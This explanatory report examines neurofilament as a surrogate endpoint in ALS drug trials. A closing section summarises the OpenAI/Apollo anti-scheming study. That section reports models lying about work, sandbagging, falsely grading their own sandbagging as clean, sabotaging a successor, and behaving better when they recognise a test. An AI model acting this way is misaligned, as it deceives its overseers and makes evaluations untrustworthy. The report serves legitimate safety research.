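The result is also a little strange, because the placebo patients switched to CNM-Au8 after week 24 and their NfL should then have moved towards that of the early starters. This happened with tofersen, where both groups ended up about two-thirds below their starting level. The former placebo patients on CNM-Au8 were still about 10% above their starting level. Perhaps the drug only stops NfL from rising, or perhaps chance and dropout explain the pattern.

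### How large a fall in NfL has to be

A 10% fall in one patient's neurofilament would mean very little, because the standard errors Clene reported imply that individual changes over 24 weeks had a standard deviation of roughly 25 to 30%. That spread reflects laboratory error, short-term fluctuation and real differences in the disease.

Averaging over many patients removes most random variation, and the confidence interval accounts for the rest. Still, one patient can noticeably shift a small group's average. If one of the 41 placebo patients had fallen and suffered a head injury that tripled their NfL, the group's average would have risen by almost 3%, more than a quarter of the effect.

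Larger trials would not remove any effect the drug has on NfL that is unrelated to nerve damage. In the simple model of release and clearance, a drug that only sped up clearance would have to make clearance 2.5 times as fast to match tofersen's 60% reduction. There is no particular reason to think CNM-Au8 speeds up clearance, but matching its reduction would take an increase of only about 10%, and a modest change in how the kidneys handle the fragments might be enough.

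Body weight could have a similar effect, since heavier people have lower NfL and ALS patients tend to lose weight. A drug that helped patients keep weight on might lower NfL slightly without protecting any nerves. In HEALEY, weight loss could also have raised NfL in treated patients, because more of them had diarrhoea (19% against 7%) and nausea. Inflammation is harder to classify. If it damages motor neurons, a drug that calms it lowers NfL by protecting them. But NfL also comes from other nerve cells, and protecting those might do nothing for a patient's strength.

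Even if the 10% reduction is real and reflects less nerve damage, whether it predicts a benefit depends on the surrogate threshold effect. CNM-Au8's confidence interval extends down to a reduction of only 0.4%, so the drug would fail almost any threshold.

Clene's answer comes from two groups of patients who never took the drug, 1,671 in Germany and Austria and 380 in the United States. Clene (2026) found that a 10% decline in NfL in these patients was associated with a 6 to 10% lower risk of death. The company planned these large analyses in advance, but they concern natural differences between patients, and Clene acknowledges that they establish only that changes in NfL are prognostic.

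A 10% effect on function would be very hard to detect. If function improves in proportion to NfL, a typical ALS patient would lose about half an ALSFRS-R point less over 24 weeks. Judging from the precision of HEALEY's result, a trial of the same design would need roughly 2,100 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the analysis had 284. The missed endpoint is therefore consistent with the NfL result, whether the drug has a very small benefit or none.

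### Survival and the patients whose NfL fell

Clene's estimates of the survival benefit are far larger. According to Clene (2025), patients originally assigned to 30 mg had a 73% lower risk of death over one year than patients in another arm of the platform (hazard ratio 0.27, interval 0.10 to 0.77). Most of that comparison group had taken zilucoplan, an experimental drug that did not slow ALS.

If a 10% fall in NfL predicts at most a 10% lower risk of death, that fall cannot explain a 73% reduction in risk. Either the estimated survival benefit is much too high, or the drug extends survival mostly through a mechanism that NfL doesn't reflect. The second possibility would be very good for patients, but it would mean that NfL is a poor guide to what this drug does.

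The comparison group has changed, too. In 2023 Clene used HEALEY's placebo patients and adjusted for their later switch to the drug, which gave a hazard ratio of 0.40. By August 2026 it was using 329 patients from two other arms, about three-quarters of whom had taken other experimental drugs. The estimates all favour CNM-Au8, but they are not independent confirmations because they reuse the same few dozen treated patients.

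In its newest analyses, Clene tries to connect survival to NfL. It divided 57 patients on 30 mg into 38 whose NfL fell or stayed stable and 19 whose NfL rose. The first group had a 38% lower risk of death than the 329 controls (hazard ratio 0.62, confidence interval 0.40 to 0.97), while the second group's risk did not differ significantly from that of the controls.

A drug with no effect could produce much the same result. Clene (2026) had reported in January that, among patients who never took CNM-Au8, those whose NfL rose fastest had 2.3 to 2.6 times the others' risk of death. Suppose two-thirds of patients have stable or falling NfL. During a study, 20% of them die, compared with 50% of the rest, so 30% die overall, whether or not they take the drug. Comparing the treated patients who have stable or falling NfL with all the controls then gives 20% against 30%, a risk one-third lower, even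 though the drug had no effect.

Many of these "responders" would also have had a fall in NfL on placebo. Assuming a normal distribution, the average changes and spread in HEALEY imply that NfL would fall in nearly four in ten placebo patients. Clene found a fall in 57% of patients on 30 mg. In one analysis that Clene presented to the FDA in 2024, the favourable group included patients with no NfL reading at week 24.

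Clene recognises the problem and, at the FDA's request, did a better analysis. It used only characteristics recorded before treatment to predict whose NfL would fall or stay stable on the drug, and grouped both treated patients and controls by that prediction. Among predicted responders, the risk of death was 41% lower on the drug (hazard ratio 0.59, confidence interval 0.37 to 0.94). Among the others, the hazard ratio was 1.20 (0.64 to 2.24).

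This removes the bias in the simple comparison and is Clene's best evidence that the benefit is associated with the effect on NfL, but it is post hoc. A rough test based on the two ratios' intervals gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference between them, without adjusting for the many other analyses Clene has run.

Clene also repeated the analysis with other measurements in place of NfL, to check that the method does not link every measurement to benefit. One was GFAP, a protein from the brain's support cells, which showed no relation to benefit. Yet eight months earlier the company had presented GFAP as supporting evidence because it fell "in lock-step" with NfL. If the two markers move together that closely, it is hard to see why only NfL would identify the patients who benefit.

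### Expanded-access patients

Clene measured NfL in an expanded access programme, which lets seriously ill patients take an unapproved drug outside a trial. The US National Institutes of Health funded the programme, which enrolled 183 people with generally more advanced ALS than trial participants. Everyone received CNM-Au8, so Clene took matched controls from ANSWER ALS, the American cohort mentioned above. It had considered a larger European dataset but concluded that it did not meet the FDA's quality standards.

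Across all matched patients, average NfL over 36 weeks was 8.6% lower on the drug (interval 0.5% to 16%), close to the result in HEALEY. But the primary analysis included only patients whose disease had not begun in the muscles used for speech and swallowing, and the difference among them was not significant (p = 0.21). Clene's announcement led with the positive result for the full group.

The smaller group may have had too few patients. A bigger concern is that these patients were not randomised. A difference of 9% between two separate cohorts could come from how clinics stored the blood, a shift in a laboratory's calibration, or which patients stayed well enough to give samples. These problems largely cancel out between the arms of a randomised trial, but matching patients on recorded characteristics does little to correct them.

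The survival data from expanded access raise similar doubts. Clene's *FDA Provides Roadmap for Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2024) reports a 31% lower risk of death than in matched controls from three other datasets. Patients have to live long enough to join such a programme, which biases the comparison in the drug's favour, but many joined because they were too ill for trials, which biases it against the drug.

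### What the FDA told Clene

In late 2023 the FDA judged that the reductions in NfL "were insufficient to support accelerated approval at this time", according to Clene's announcement, quoted in BioSpace's *FDA Denies Accelerated Approval for Clene’s ALS Candidate*. In September 2024 Clene said the agency had again found its data inadequate for an application.

After a meeting that November, the FDA suggested that Clene might strengthen its case by looking for the same NfL effect in expanded-access patients, measuring other markers of the disease, and relating NfL to survival. The FDA left for its formal review whether NfL can serve as a surrogate for this drug and whether a change of this size is reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

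Clene and the FDA met again in March 2026. According to the minutes, as Clene quotes them, the proposed data "may be capable of supporting the submission and review" of an application. That is closer to permission to apply than to a judgment of the evidence. The agency also reminded Clene that it had to show that the drug affected NfL and that the effect was large enough to matter.

Clene announced on 19 October that it had submitted the application earlier that month. The company based its request for accelerated approval on NfL data and clinical outcomes, according to secwatch.observer's *Clene submits FDA NDA for ALS drug CNM-Au8, seeking accelerated approval* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator. The request relies mainly on NfL because survival is the clinical outcome itself and so cannot be a surrogate. According to MarketBeat, Clene's chief executive,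 Rob Etherington, told investors that "the reason to approve the drug is on a neurofilament path".

The October filing included no decision date or statement that the FDA had accepted the application for review. The agency normally has 60 days to decide whether to accept an application, and in this case that period ends in December. Clene was hoping for an approval decision in mid-2027, according to an October report by MarketBeat.

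### The planned confirmatory trial

The start of RESTORE-ALS, the trial meant to confirm a benefit, has been delayed repeatedly. The RESCUE-ALS investigators expected it to start in 2023. In 2024, Clene planned to begin enrolling before it submitted the application. In its results for early 2026, Clene (2026) said it planned to start the trial in the first quarter of 2027. Under the 2022 rules on confirmatory trials, another delay could affect the FDA's decision.

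The design suits its purpose because the primary endpoint is survival and the secondary endpoint is the time until the disease clearly worsens, so the trial would not rely on one proxy to confirm another. Clene also plans to divide patients by their NfL level at the start and to specify the NfL analyses in advance. If the drug lowered NfL by 10% again and also lengthened survival, that would be much stronger evidence than anything in the current application.

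### The surrogate argument compared with tofersen's

| | Tofersen (VALOR) | CNM-Au8 (HEALEY) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Protein that causes the disease | Energy supply of cells |
| Patients assigned to drug / placebo | 72 / 36 | 120 / 41, plus 123 shared placebo |
| NfL relative to placebo | 60% lower | 10% lower |
| Faster clearance that would give the same NfL | 2.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Effect on function | 1.4 points fewer lost (−1.3 to 4.1) | 3% slower disease (22% slower to 18% faster) |
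| Confirmatory trial at time of application | Recruiting | Planned |

Clene argues that the FDA has already accepted NfL once, that dying nerve fibres release it whatever the cause of the disease, and that a randomised trial and a separate group of patients show similar reductions in NfL. It also argues that ALS patients can benefit without a dramatic fall in NfL, and that accelerated approval doesn't require proof. The drug seems fairly safe. Clene counts more than 1,280 patient-years of treatment without a serious side effect that investigators attributed to the drug, while nearly 9% of patients on tofersen had serious neurological events. Approving CNM-Au8 by mistake would therefore probably do less medical harm than approving tofersen by mistake.

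The FDA has been the most important sceptic. It issued refusals in 2023 and 2024 and still questions the size of the effect. NeurologyLive (2026) adds that the studies behind the application differ from one another and that few of the results have been peer reviewed.

The two cases differ most in the evidence that the drug did what its makers intended. In VALOR, SOD1 protein fell by about a third, so the investigators could see tofersen acting on its target before NfL fell. The supporting markers that Clene emphasises in ALS patients, such as GFAP, do not measure the cells' energy supply. They may show that something changed in the nervous system, but not that CNM-Au8 changed it in the way Clene proposes.

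Rarity was also a stronger argument for tofersen than it is for CNM-Au8. Many of the FDA's advisers thought SOD1-ALS was too rare for another placebo-controlled trial in patients with symptoms, but ALS as a whole is more than 30 times as common. Even a trial of 2,000 people might be feasible across several countries, though it would be slow and expensive, and many current patients would die before the results came out.

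## Ulefnersen, Relyvrio and other ALS drugs: did neurofilament and function agree?

Tofersen and CNM-Au8 both lowered NfL in trials that found no clear effect on function, so those trials could not show whether NfL and function change together. By contrast, ulefnersen, an antisense drug for another inherited form of ALS, met its goal for function and survival in September 2026. Relyvrio slowed patients' decline in a small trial without lowering neurofilament, but a much larger trial later found no benefit.

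### The first 12 patients on ulefnersen

Mutations in the FUS gene cause about 1% of ALS cases. This form of the disease usually begins between the ages of 16 and 40, and few patients live more than three years after their first paralysis, according to Umeå universitet's *Nytt ALS-läkemedel ger hopp till patienter med ovanlig mutation*. The Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society (2025) estimates that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide have this form.

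Ulefnersen works much like tofersen. It binds to RNA from the FUS gene, so cells make less FUS protein. It was formerly called jacifusen, after Jaci Hermstad of Iowa, the first person to receive it. Her sister Alex also had the disease, and tissue Alex donated helped start the research, as their mother recalls in *A Statement From Lori Hermstad* (2026).

*Antisense oligonucleotide jacifusen for FUS-ALS* (Shneider, Harms and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 people whom doctors in the United States and Switzerland treated outside the main trial, before it reported. Their median age was 26, and treatment lasted between 3 and 34 months. The doctors raised the dose as they learned more about safety, from 20 mg at the start to 120 mg a month for the last patients to enrol.

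NfL in the spinal fluid fell by up to 83% after six months, but most of the patients kept losing function. One recovered some function after ten months, which the researchers called unprecedented. Another had no symptoms at the start and none later, and electrical tests of that person's muscles improved. Two patients died during the programme, and the researchers attributed neither death to the drug. Post-mortem tissue from four patients contained less FUS protein.

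This is weak evidence that NfL improved while patients got worse. The 83% is the largest reduction in the group, not the average, and "kept declining" could describe very different rates of decline. Suppose a patient had been losing two ALSFRS-R points a month. If decline slowed in proportion to NfL, an 83% reduction would leave a loss of about a third of a point a month, or four points a year. The patient would still be declining, but the drug would be working extremely well. If the patient kept losing two points a month, NfL would have been badly misleading.

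To tell these two possibilities apart, we would need to know how the same patients would have fared without the drug, but the programme had no control group. Past patients are a poor substitute for one because FUS-ALS differs so much from person to person. Harms (2026), in *Clinical Course of FUS ALS*, reviewed the records of 147 patients from 13 centres and found that age at onset, symptoms and speed of progression all varied greatly.

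### How FUSION tested ulefnersen

Ionis, which developed ulefnersen, started a randomised trial called FUSION in June 2021. The trial enrolled 89 people at 25 hospitals. In the randomised part, two-thirds received the drug and one-third placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which.

According to the Dutch trial register Onderzoek met Mensen, patients received seven spinal injections of 100 mg or placebo over 60 weeks, and the main assessment came 12 weeks later, on day 505. This gave the drug far longer to affect function than tofersen had in the 28-week VALOR trial.

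FUSION accepted patients as young as ten. It put everyone under 30 in the first group, however fast their disease was progressing, because FUS-ALS tends to be aggressive in the young. Patients aged 30 to 65 joined them if they had been losing at least 0.4 ALSFRS-R points a month, and those who had been losing less formed a second group. Unlike VALOR, FUSION included both groups in its primary analysis. That analysis excluded a third group of up to 12 young patients whose breathing was already poor.

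The primary endpoint ranks patients on a combination of their ALSFRS-R score, the time until "rescue", and the time until death or permanent ventilation. Rescue means a patient who is deteriorating badly can leave the blinded part of the trial and receive ulefnersen openly. A patient qualifies if, on day 253 or later, their score is below 15 and at least 10 points lower than at the start, and a second assessment at least four weeks later confirms it. Counting rescue as a bad outcome stops patients who switch to the drug from making the placebo group look healthier than it is. NfL levels in blood and spinal fluid are secondary endpoints.

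Ionis changed the primary endpoint during the trial. The registry history in DataLookout's *FUSION* lists one revision before the first patient enrolled and another afterwards, when the company also raised the planned enrolment from 64 to 77, but it doesn't include the old or new wording. The MND Association still lists the main outcome as the change in ALSFRS-R by day 225, while the International Alliance of ALS/MND Associations lists it as the combined ranking on day 505, so one of the revisions may have more than doubled the time before the main assessment.

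Changing an endpoint is most worrying when the company has already seen how the treatments compare on each measure. FUSION was still blinded, and the company had good scientific reasons to lengthen the assessment, since VALOR's 28 weeks had probably been too short. But it also revised the list of secondary endpoints after recruitment had closed, so anyone judging the NfL result will need to check it against the final analysis plan.

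### What FUSION found

Ionis and its partner Otsuka announced positive results for ulefnersen on 22 September 2026, and the ALS Association (2026) reported that the drug had met its primary endpoint. Umeå University, which ran the trial's only Nordic site, reported that patients on the drug lived longer, had less nervous system damage and could manage everyday activities for longer. The disease stopped progressing in several patients.

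"Less damage to the nervous system" presumably refers to NfL, the trial's main measure of such damage, but the university did not name the marker or give figures for any of these results. In October, Delaryd (2026) noted in *Nytt läkemedel mot ovanlig form av ALS visar lovande resultat* that the study had not yet appeared in a scientific journal.

The success on the primary endpoint is the main evidence here. Reports of patients who stopped getting worse are harder to interpret, because some ALS patients stabilise without treatment, as several on placebo did in VALOR. Stabilisation over 72 weeks would be more surprising in FUS-ALS, but we need to know how many patients on placebo were also stable.

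Umeå University also wrote that ulefnersen seems to work at least as well in FUS-ALS as tofersen does in SOD1-ALS, though it acknowledged that nobody has compared the two drugs directly. If that is right, FUSION showed in a randomised trial that a drug both reduced nerve damage and clearly helped patients, which VALOR could not show. The 12 earlier patients would then illustrate why continued decline in a group without controls should not be given too much weight.

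For NfL as a surrogate, the size of a drug's effects on NfL and on function matters as much as their direction. The hypothetical drug A would lower NfL by 60% and slow patients' decline by 60%. If a drug lowered NfL by 60% but slowed decline by only 15%, someone judging it by NfL would be right that it helped but would greatly overestimate how much.

FUSION also shows that a placebo-controlled trial with a clinical endpoint can succeed in a very rare form of ALS. Many of the FDA's advisers had thought such a trial infeasible for tofersen, but by then VALOR participants could already take the drug, whereas people with FUS-ALS had no approved drug for their mutation. FUSION also took five years to produce a result, longer than many of the patients could expect to live.

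### Relyvrio's small positive trial

Relyvrio, or AMX0035, combines two older compounds, sodium phenylbutyrate and taurursodiol. Amylyx Pharmaceuticals developed it to relieve stress in the nerve cell's endoplasmic reticulum, where the cell folds many of its proteins, and in its mitochondria, which supply its energy. Like CNM-Au8, it was meant for ALS in general.

In the company's CENTAUR trial, 89 patients took the drug and 48 took placebo for 24 weeks. Paganoni and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 that patients on the drug lost 1.24 ALSFRS-R points a month, compared with 1.66 on placebo. The difference of 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.81, p = 0.03) met the trial's primary endpoint.

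The neurofilament data did not support this result. CENTAUR's planned marker was phosphorylated neurofilament heavy chain, which, like NfL, leaks from damaged nerve fibres. Its level in blood did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did muscle strength. A later analysis found lower levels of two inflammation markers, C-reactive protein and YKL-40, in patients on the drug.

A long-term follow-up seemed to strengthen the case for Relyvrio. Patients who started on the drug had a median survival of 25.0 months, against 18.5 for those who started on placebo, with a hazard ratio of 0.56 (0.34 to 0.92). Many patients in both groups took the drug after the first 24 weeks, so the follow-up compared early and delayed starters, as researchers later did for tofersen.

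In March 2022 the FDA's advisers voted six to four that the data did not establish that the drug was effective. In September, after Amylyx submitted further analyses, they voted seven to two in favour of approval. At the second meeting, one of the company's chief executives promised to take the drug off the market if PHOENIX, a larger trial already under way, did not succeed.

The FDA approved Relyvrio later that month. It granted regular approval because the evidence came from a clinical outcome, but it acknowledged more uncertainty than usual and cited the seriousness of the disease.

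### PHOENIX and the withdrawal

PHOENIX enrolled 664 people, almost five times as many as CENTAUR, and treated them for twice as long. In March 2024 Amylyx announced that the change in ALSFRS-R over 48 weeks did not differ significantly between drug and placebo (p = 0.667). The secondary endpoints showed no significant benefit either. The following month the company began withdrawing Relyvrio in the United States and Canada.

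Relyvrio had been on the American market for about a year and a half. Its regular approval did not require Amylyx to confirm a benefit, so the drug's quick removal depended heavily on the company's promise. Tofersen came to market with weaker evidence on function, but with a formal requirement to complete the ATLAS trial.

PHOENIX enrolled a somewhat broader group of patients than CENTAUR, which had selected people likely to decline quickly, so PHOENIX does not strictly rule out a benefit in patients like CENTAUR's. But it was larger and longer, which makes it a much stronger test, and the simplest explanation is that CENTAUR's result was mostly due to chance.

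We should expect chance results like this when most drugs fail. Suppose one in ten experimental ALS drugs works and a trial detects 80% of those that do. Out of 1,000 drugs, 100 would work, and 80 of those would have positive trials. Of the 900 that don't work, about 23 (2.5%) would appear beneficial at the usual level of significance. More than a fifth of the positive trials would therefore be false positives. If only one drug in twenty worked, more than a third would be.

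Even when a small positive trial is right that a drug works, its result will tend to overestimate the effect, because a small trial can reach significance only if it finds a fairly large one. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it affects clinical scores as much as blood tests. The ALSFRS-R also depends partly on patients' own reports, which could be biased if patients guess that they are taking the drug. Relyvrio often upsets the stomach, which may let some of them guess.

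Edaravone may be a second case. The FDA approved the intravenous form for ALS in 2017, largely because of a Japanese trial of 137 patients. Those on the drug lost about 2.5 fewer ALSFRS-R points over 24 weeks than those on placebo. A later trial, ADORE, tested an oral form, and 2 Minute Medicine's *In phase 3 ADORE results, oral edaravone did not improve functional decline* (2026) reports no significant benefit for function or survival. ADORE makes the first result less convincing but doesn't prove it wrong, because the formulation was different and the Japanese trial had selected its patients unusually narrowly.

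In these cases, the clinical results were open to doubt as well as the marker. Function is what patients care about, but a trial only estimates a drug's effect on it, and an estimate from 137 people can easily be wrong. VALOR measured the effect on NfL very precisely, but it is unclear whether that effect matters to patients. Enrolling more people would make the estimate for function more reliable, but it wouldn't settle whether the effect on NfL matters.

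Relyvrio's record also bears on tofersen's long-term results. Early starters on Relyvrio had a hazard ratio of 0.56, with a confidence interval that excluded 1, but the drug still failed in PHOENIX. Tofersen's final survival results are less favourable, and their confidence intervals include 1. Unlike Relyvrio, however, tofersen produced a large fall in NfL and is used for a form of ALS with a known cause.

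For Relyvrio, neurofilament was a better guide than the ALSFRS-R, and a regulator who had insisted on a fall in neurofilament would have rejected the drug. But this is only weak evidence for the marker, because most ALS drugs fail and a rule that predicted failure every time would also have been correct about Relyvrio. It would be stronger evidence if neurofilament correctly identified a drug that works.

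### Two more failures

A mutation in the C9orf72 gene is the most common genetic cause of ALS. In people with the mutation, a short stretch of DNA repeats far too many times, and their cells make abnormal RNA and proteins from the repeats. Biogen and Ionis developed an antisense drug, BIIB078, to destroy some of this RNA.

They tested it in 106 patients in a phase 1 trial meant mainly to assess safety at increasing doses. Van den Berg and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Neurology* in 2024 that there was no reduction in neurofilament and no clinical benefit relative to placebo. Patients on the highest dose tended to decline faster than those on placebo. Ionis announced that the companies would end the programme.

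Neurofilament and function agreed here, and neither showed the benefit that the reasoning behind the drug predicted. Patients on another C9orf72 drug, Wave Life Sciences' WVE-004, also did no better by 24 weeks, even though it roughly halved the level of one of the abnormal proteins in their spinal fluid. Researchers do not know why these drugs failed. It may be because they don't target the RNA that the DNA repeat also produces in the opposite direction, or because patients are also harmed by a shortage of the normal C9orf72 protein.

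HIMALAYA tested SAR443820, a drug from Sanofi and Denali Therapeutics for ALS in general, in about 300 patients. The drug blocks RIPK1, an enzyme involved in inflammation and cell death. In February 2024 Denali announced that the drug had missed its goal for ALSFRS-R. The announcement did not include an NfL result. Later that year Sanofi stopped a trial of the same drug in multiple sclerosis because it had missed its primary endpoint, which was NfL.

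The table sets these trials beside those of tofersen and CNM-Au8. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Drug and trial | Patients | Neurofilament relative to placebo | Clinical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tofersen (VALOR) | 108 | 60% lower | 1.4 fewer points lost in 28 weeks (−1.3 to 4.1) |
| Ulefnersen (FUSION) | 89 | Less nerve damage, no figure given | Met combined goal for function and survival |
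| BIIB078 (phase 1) | 106 | No reduction | No benefit |
| CNM-Au8 (HEALEY) | 161, plus 123 shared placebo | 10% lower | 3% slower disease (22% slower to 18% faster) |
| Relyvrio (CENTAUR) | 137 | No significant difference (heavy chain) | 0.42 fewer points lost a month (0.03 to 0.81), not repeated in PHOENIX |
| SAR443820 (HIMALAYA) | About 300 | Not in the 2024 announcement | Missed goal for function |

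### What so few trials can establish

None of these trials shows a large fall in neurofilament in patients who clearly did no better, which is mildly encouraging for NfL as a surrogate. But only tofersen has a published reduction large enough to seriously test the marker, and VALOR's measurements of function were too imprecise to show whether function improved too.

A rough calculation suggests that a trial-level association, the relation between treatment effects across trials, would mean little at this stage. Four of the trials provide enough information for the calculation. Disease progression was 24% slower on tofersen (a difference of 1.4 points, compared with 5.8 points lost on placebo), 3% slower on CNM-Au8 and 25% slower on Relyvrio in CENTAUR. BIIB078 can be counted as having no effect on either measure, and Relyvrio as having none on neurofilament.

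The squared correlation across these four points is about 0.24, which would make neurofilament a poor surrogate. Replacing CENTAUR's 25% with zero, which is closer to what PHOENIX found, raises the squared correlation above 0.99 and makes neurofilament look like a nearly perfect surrogate.

Neither number is reliable. Three of the four drugs had little or no effect on neurofilament, so the slope of the line depends almost entirely on tofersen. The interval for tofersen's effect on function runs from 22% faster decline to 71% slower decline. If the true effect were at the unfavourable end, the line would slope the other way, and a larger fall in neurofilament would predict a worse outcome. The advanced colorectal cancer analysis also depended heavily on one trial, but it included nine others.

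More trials in which neither NfL nor function changes would add only points near zero, which are of little use for predicting what happens when NfL falls by half. The most informative trials would be of drugs that either lower NfL a lot or clearly help patients, regardless of their effect on the other measure. FUSION's full results should add one such trial. That would still make only two, so any surrogate threshold would be mostly guesswork.

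The older ALS drug riluzole could have been very useful here because it targets no particular gene and, according to two trials from the 1990s, extends survival by a few months. But those trials took place long before laboratories could measure NfL reliably in blood. Since riluzole is now standard treatment, a new placebo-controlled trial of its effect on NfL would be hard to justify.

### Drugs aimed at a genetic cause

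Tofersen and ulefnersen, the two drugs with the best evidence that less nerve damage and better function go together, both reduce a protein that causes the disease. *RNA疗法首个成功案例* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report from September 2026, describes a single case involving a third gene, in a doctor with slowly progressing ALS caused by a CHCHD10 mutation. He received six spinal injections of an antisense drug over a year. His blood NfL fell into the normal range, and some of his scores for movement, breathing and nerve function improved.

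There was no control to compare him with, and ALS patients occasionally improve for a while without treatment, although Björn Oskarsson of the Mayo Clinic, one of the researchers, said this is very rare. At least eight other people with CHCHD10 mutations have received the drug. Their results will matter more than his, since a patient who improves is much more likely to make the news.

Biology gives good reason to expect closer agreement for such drugs. If a toxic protein starts the disease process, removing it should reduce everything that follows, including the breakdown of nerve fibres and the loss of strength. A drug that acts later in the process may affect only one consequence of the disease.

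Targeting a genetic cause of ALS does not guarantee that a drug will work. Like tofersen, BIIB078 was an antisense drug for inherited ALS, but it improved neither neurofilament levels nor function. The FDA's argument for tofersen relied on both the genetic target and neurofilament, and in these trials that combination has held up better than a genetic target alone.

It is still unknown whether neurofilament and function agree in ALS in general, because none of the drugs in the table for this wider group lowered neurofilament by much. The largest fall, with CNM-Au8, was 10%. This could mean that NfL is a good guide only when a drug removes the cause of the disease, but it could equally mean that no drug for the other 90% or more of patients has yet protected enough nerve fibres to show whether NfL is a good guide for them.

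## Anti-scheming training: lower scores in models that recognise tests

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained two models not to deceive people. The rate of deception in their tests fell about thirtyfold. But the trained models more often wrote that they seemed to be in a test, and the researchers showed that recognising a test makes deception less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. Drug trials don't have this problem with NfL, because the level in a patient's blood doesn't depend on whether anyone will measure it.

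### From scheming to covert actions

An AI model schemes when it secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a summary of the joint study, says that to scheme, a model must have unintended goals, pursue them consistently across many situations, and know enough about its own circumstances to act on that knowledge. The researchers found no sign that the models of the time pursued long-term goals of their own, so they measured covert actions instead. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Examples include lying about finished work and sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose.

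The score therefore uses behaviour in tests as a proxy for behaviour in use, and small deceptions as a proxy for the long-term schemes that future models might attempt.

The researchers set up situations in which deception would help with some goal, without telling the models to deceive anyone, and found covert actions in models from several companies. In one test, OpenAI's o3 learned that a finding of sandbagging would stop its deployment, and then had to grade a record of its own sandbagging. It sometimes falsely graded the record as clean, and sometimes graded it honestly, but only because it had correctly worked out that the situation was a test of its alignment. The honest grade would count as a success in a score based only on actions.

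### How the training worked

The method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason from written principles before it acts. In this study the principles filled at most about a page. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, and to refuse and raise the problem when it cannot comply. The model also may not excuse a violation by arguing that the end justifies the means.

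Marius Hobbhahn, in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, described the steps. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research.

1. The researchers gave the model the principles along with a set of training tasks, and recorded its written reasoning and its actions.
2. They kept only the runs in which the model acted honestly and reasoned from the principles.
3. They trained the model to imitate those runs with the principles removed from the prompt, so that it had to absorb them.
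4. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They rewarded honest actions and ignored the reasoning.

They left the reasoning out of the last step because training a model against a monitor can hide a behaviour without removing it.

The training tasks were narrow. Each gave the model a rule and a job it could finish only by secretly breaking that rule. The right response was to decline and explain why. A model could have earned full marks by refusing every task, so the researchers mixed in nearly identical ones that it could complete without breaking the rule.

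### Test settings and results

The 26 tests, with more than 180 scenarios, were much broader than the training. Different researchers had built them separately, using different methods. They covered sabotage, sandbagging, cheating on tasks and misreporting facts, in settings such as software projects, company offices and strategy games.

An action counted as covert only if the model's written reasoning showed beyond doubt that it meant to deceive. Hobbhahn said that about six people spent several days reading the reasoning to check. A looser standard would roughly double the rates.

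| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions before training | 13% | 8.7% |
| Covert actions after training | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Runs with written recognition of a test, before | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Runs with written recognition of a test, after | 4.5% | 5.5% |

In the few remaining failures, the models either ignored the principles, quoted them but lied anyway, or, very rarely, invented a principle that required lying.

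The effect held up fairly well in two further checks. When the researchers gave the trained o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, using more than a hundred times as much computation as the anti-scheming training, its rate of covert actions rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%. They also trained a fresh copy of o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, and then applied the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the hidden goal, although determined probing still brought out some covert sabotage. In a few runs the model instead sabotaged its successor openly and emailed people about it. But a real schemer might resist the anti-scheming training, and nobody had trained this model to do so.

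OpenAI also measured deception, such as ChatGPT falsely saying it has fixed a user's code, in chat conversations that resemble real use. The rate fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a 55% reduction, compared with 97% in the 26 tests. OpenAI warns that the two figures come from different methods, and says it does not fully understand why the chat result was weaker. One possible reason is that the models recognised the artificial tests more easily. Another is that everyday overclaiming has little in common with the training tasks, in which a model had to choose between completing a job and following a rule.

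### How much of the improvement recognition explains

A model might score low in the tests because it has learned not to deceive, or because it has learned to spot tests of deception and be honest in those. Only the first would help in ordinary use.

To find out whether recognising a test changes o3's behaviour, the researchers edited its reasoning. They took runs in which o3 had written that it was in a test, removed those remarks, and had the model continue, repeating this until none remained. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. (The 13% is the rate in these selected runs, and matches o3's rate across all the tests by coincidence.) When they inserted such remarks into runs that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, these results show that recognition causes better behaviour, rather than just being correlated with it.

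The two summaries of the study attribute part of the improvement to recognition but don't say how much, and Hobbhahn thought recognition was very unlikely to explain all of it. The published figures allow a rough check. The share of runs in which o3 wrote that it was being tested rose by 2.2 percentage points. If recognition cut the rate of covert actions in those extra runs from 24% to 13%, it would explain about a quarter of a percentage point of the 12.6-point improvement, or 2% of it. Even if recognition stopped o3 from deceiving someone in every one of those runs, it would explain less than a fifth of the improvement. Under the same extreme assumption, the larger rise in o4-mini's recognition would explain just over half of that model's improvement.

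Models may also recognise tests without writing it down, and this could matter much more. Even if o3 never recognised a test before training and always did afterwards, an effect of the size found in the experiment would cut covert actions by a little under half, not by 97%. To explain the whole drop, recognition would need to have a far larger effect than the experiment suggests. Its effect could be somewhat larger, because deleting the visible remarks may leave the recognition itself in place, as Hobbhahn pointed out in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

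### A real improvement of uncertain size

Apollo Research and OpenAI concluded that the training substantially reduces covert actions but is not enough for future models. A more sceptical reading is that the training taught the models when to behave well, which would make the result a case of adversarial Goodhart. OpenAI acknowledges that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide its scheming.

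After training, the models usually cited the principles as their reason for being honest, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had selected runs in which they did so. The breadth of the tests is better evidence, and so is the chat result, because those conversations look more like ordinary use. The models also often misjudged what a test was for, which would make it hard for them to fake good behaviour on 26 different tests. The training most likely reduced deception in ordinary use too, but by much less than thirtyfold.

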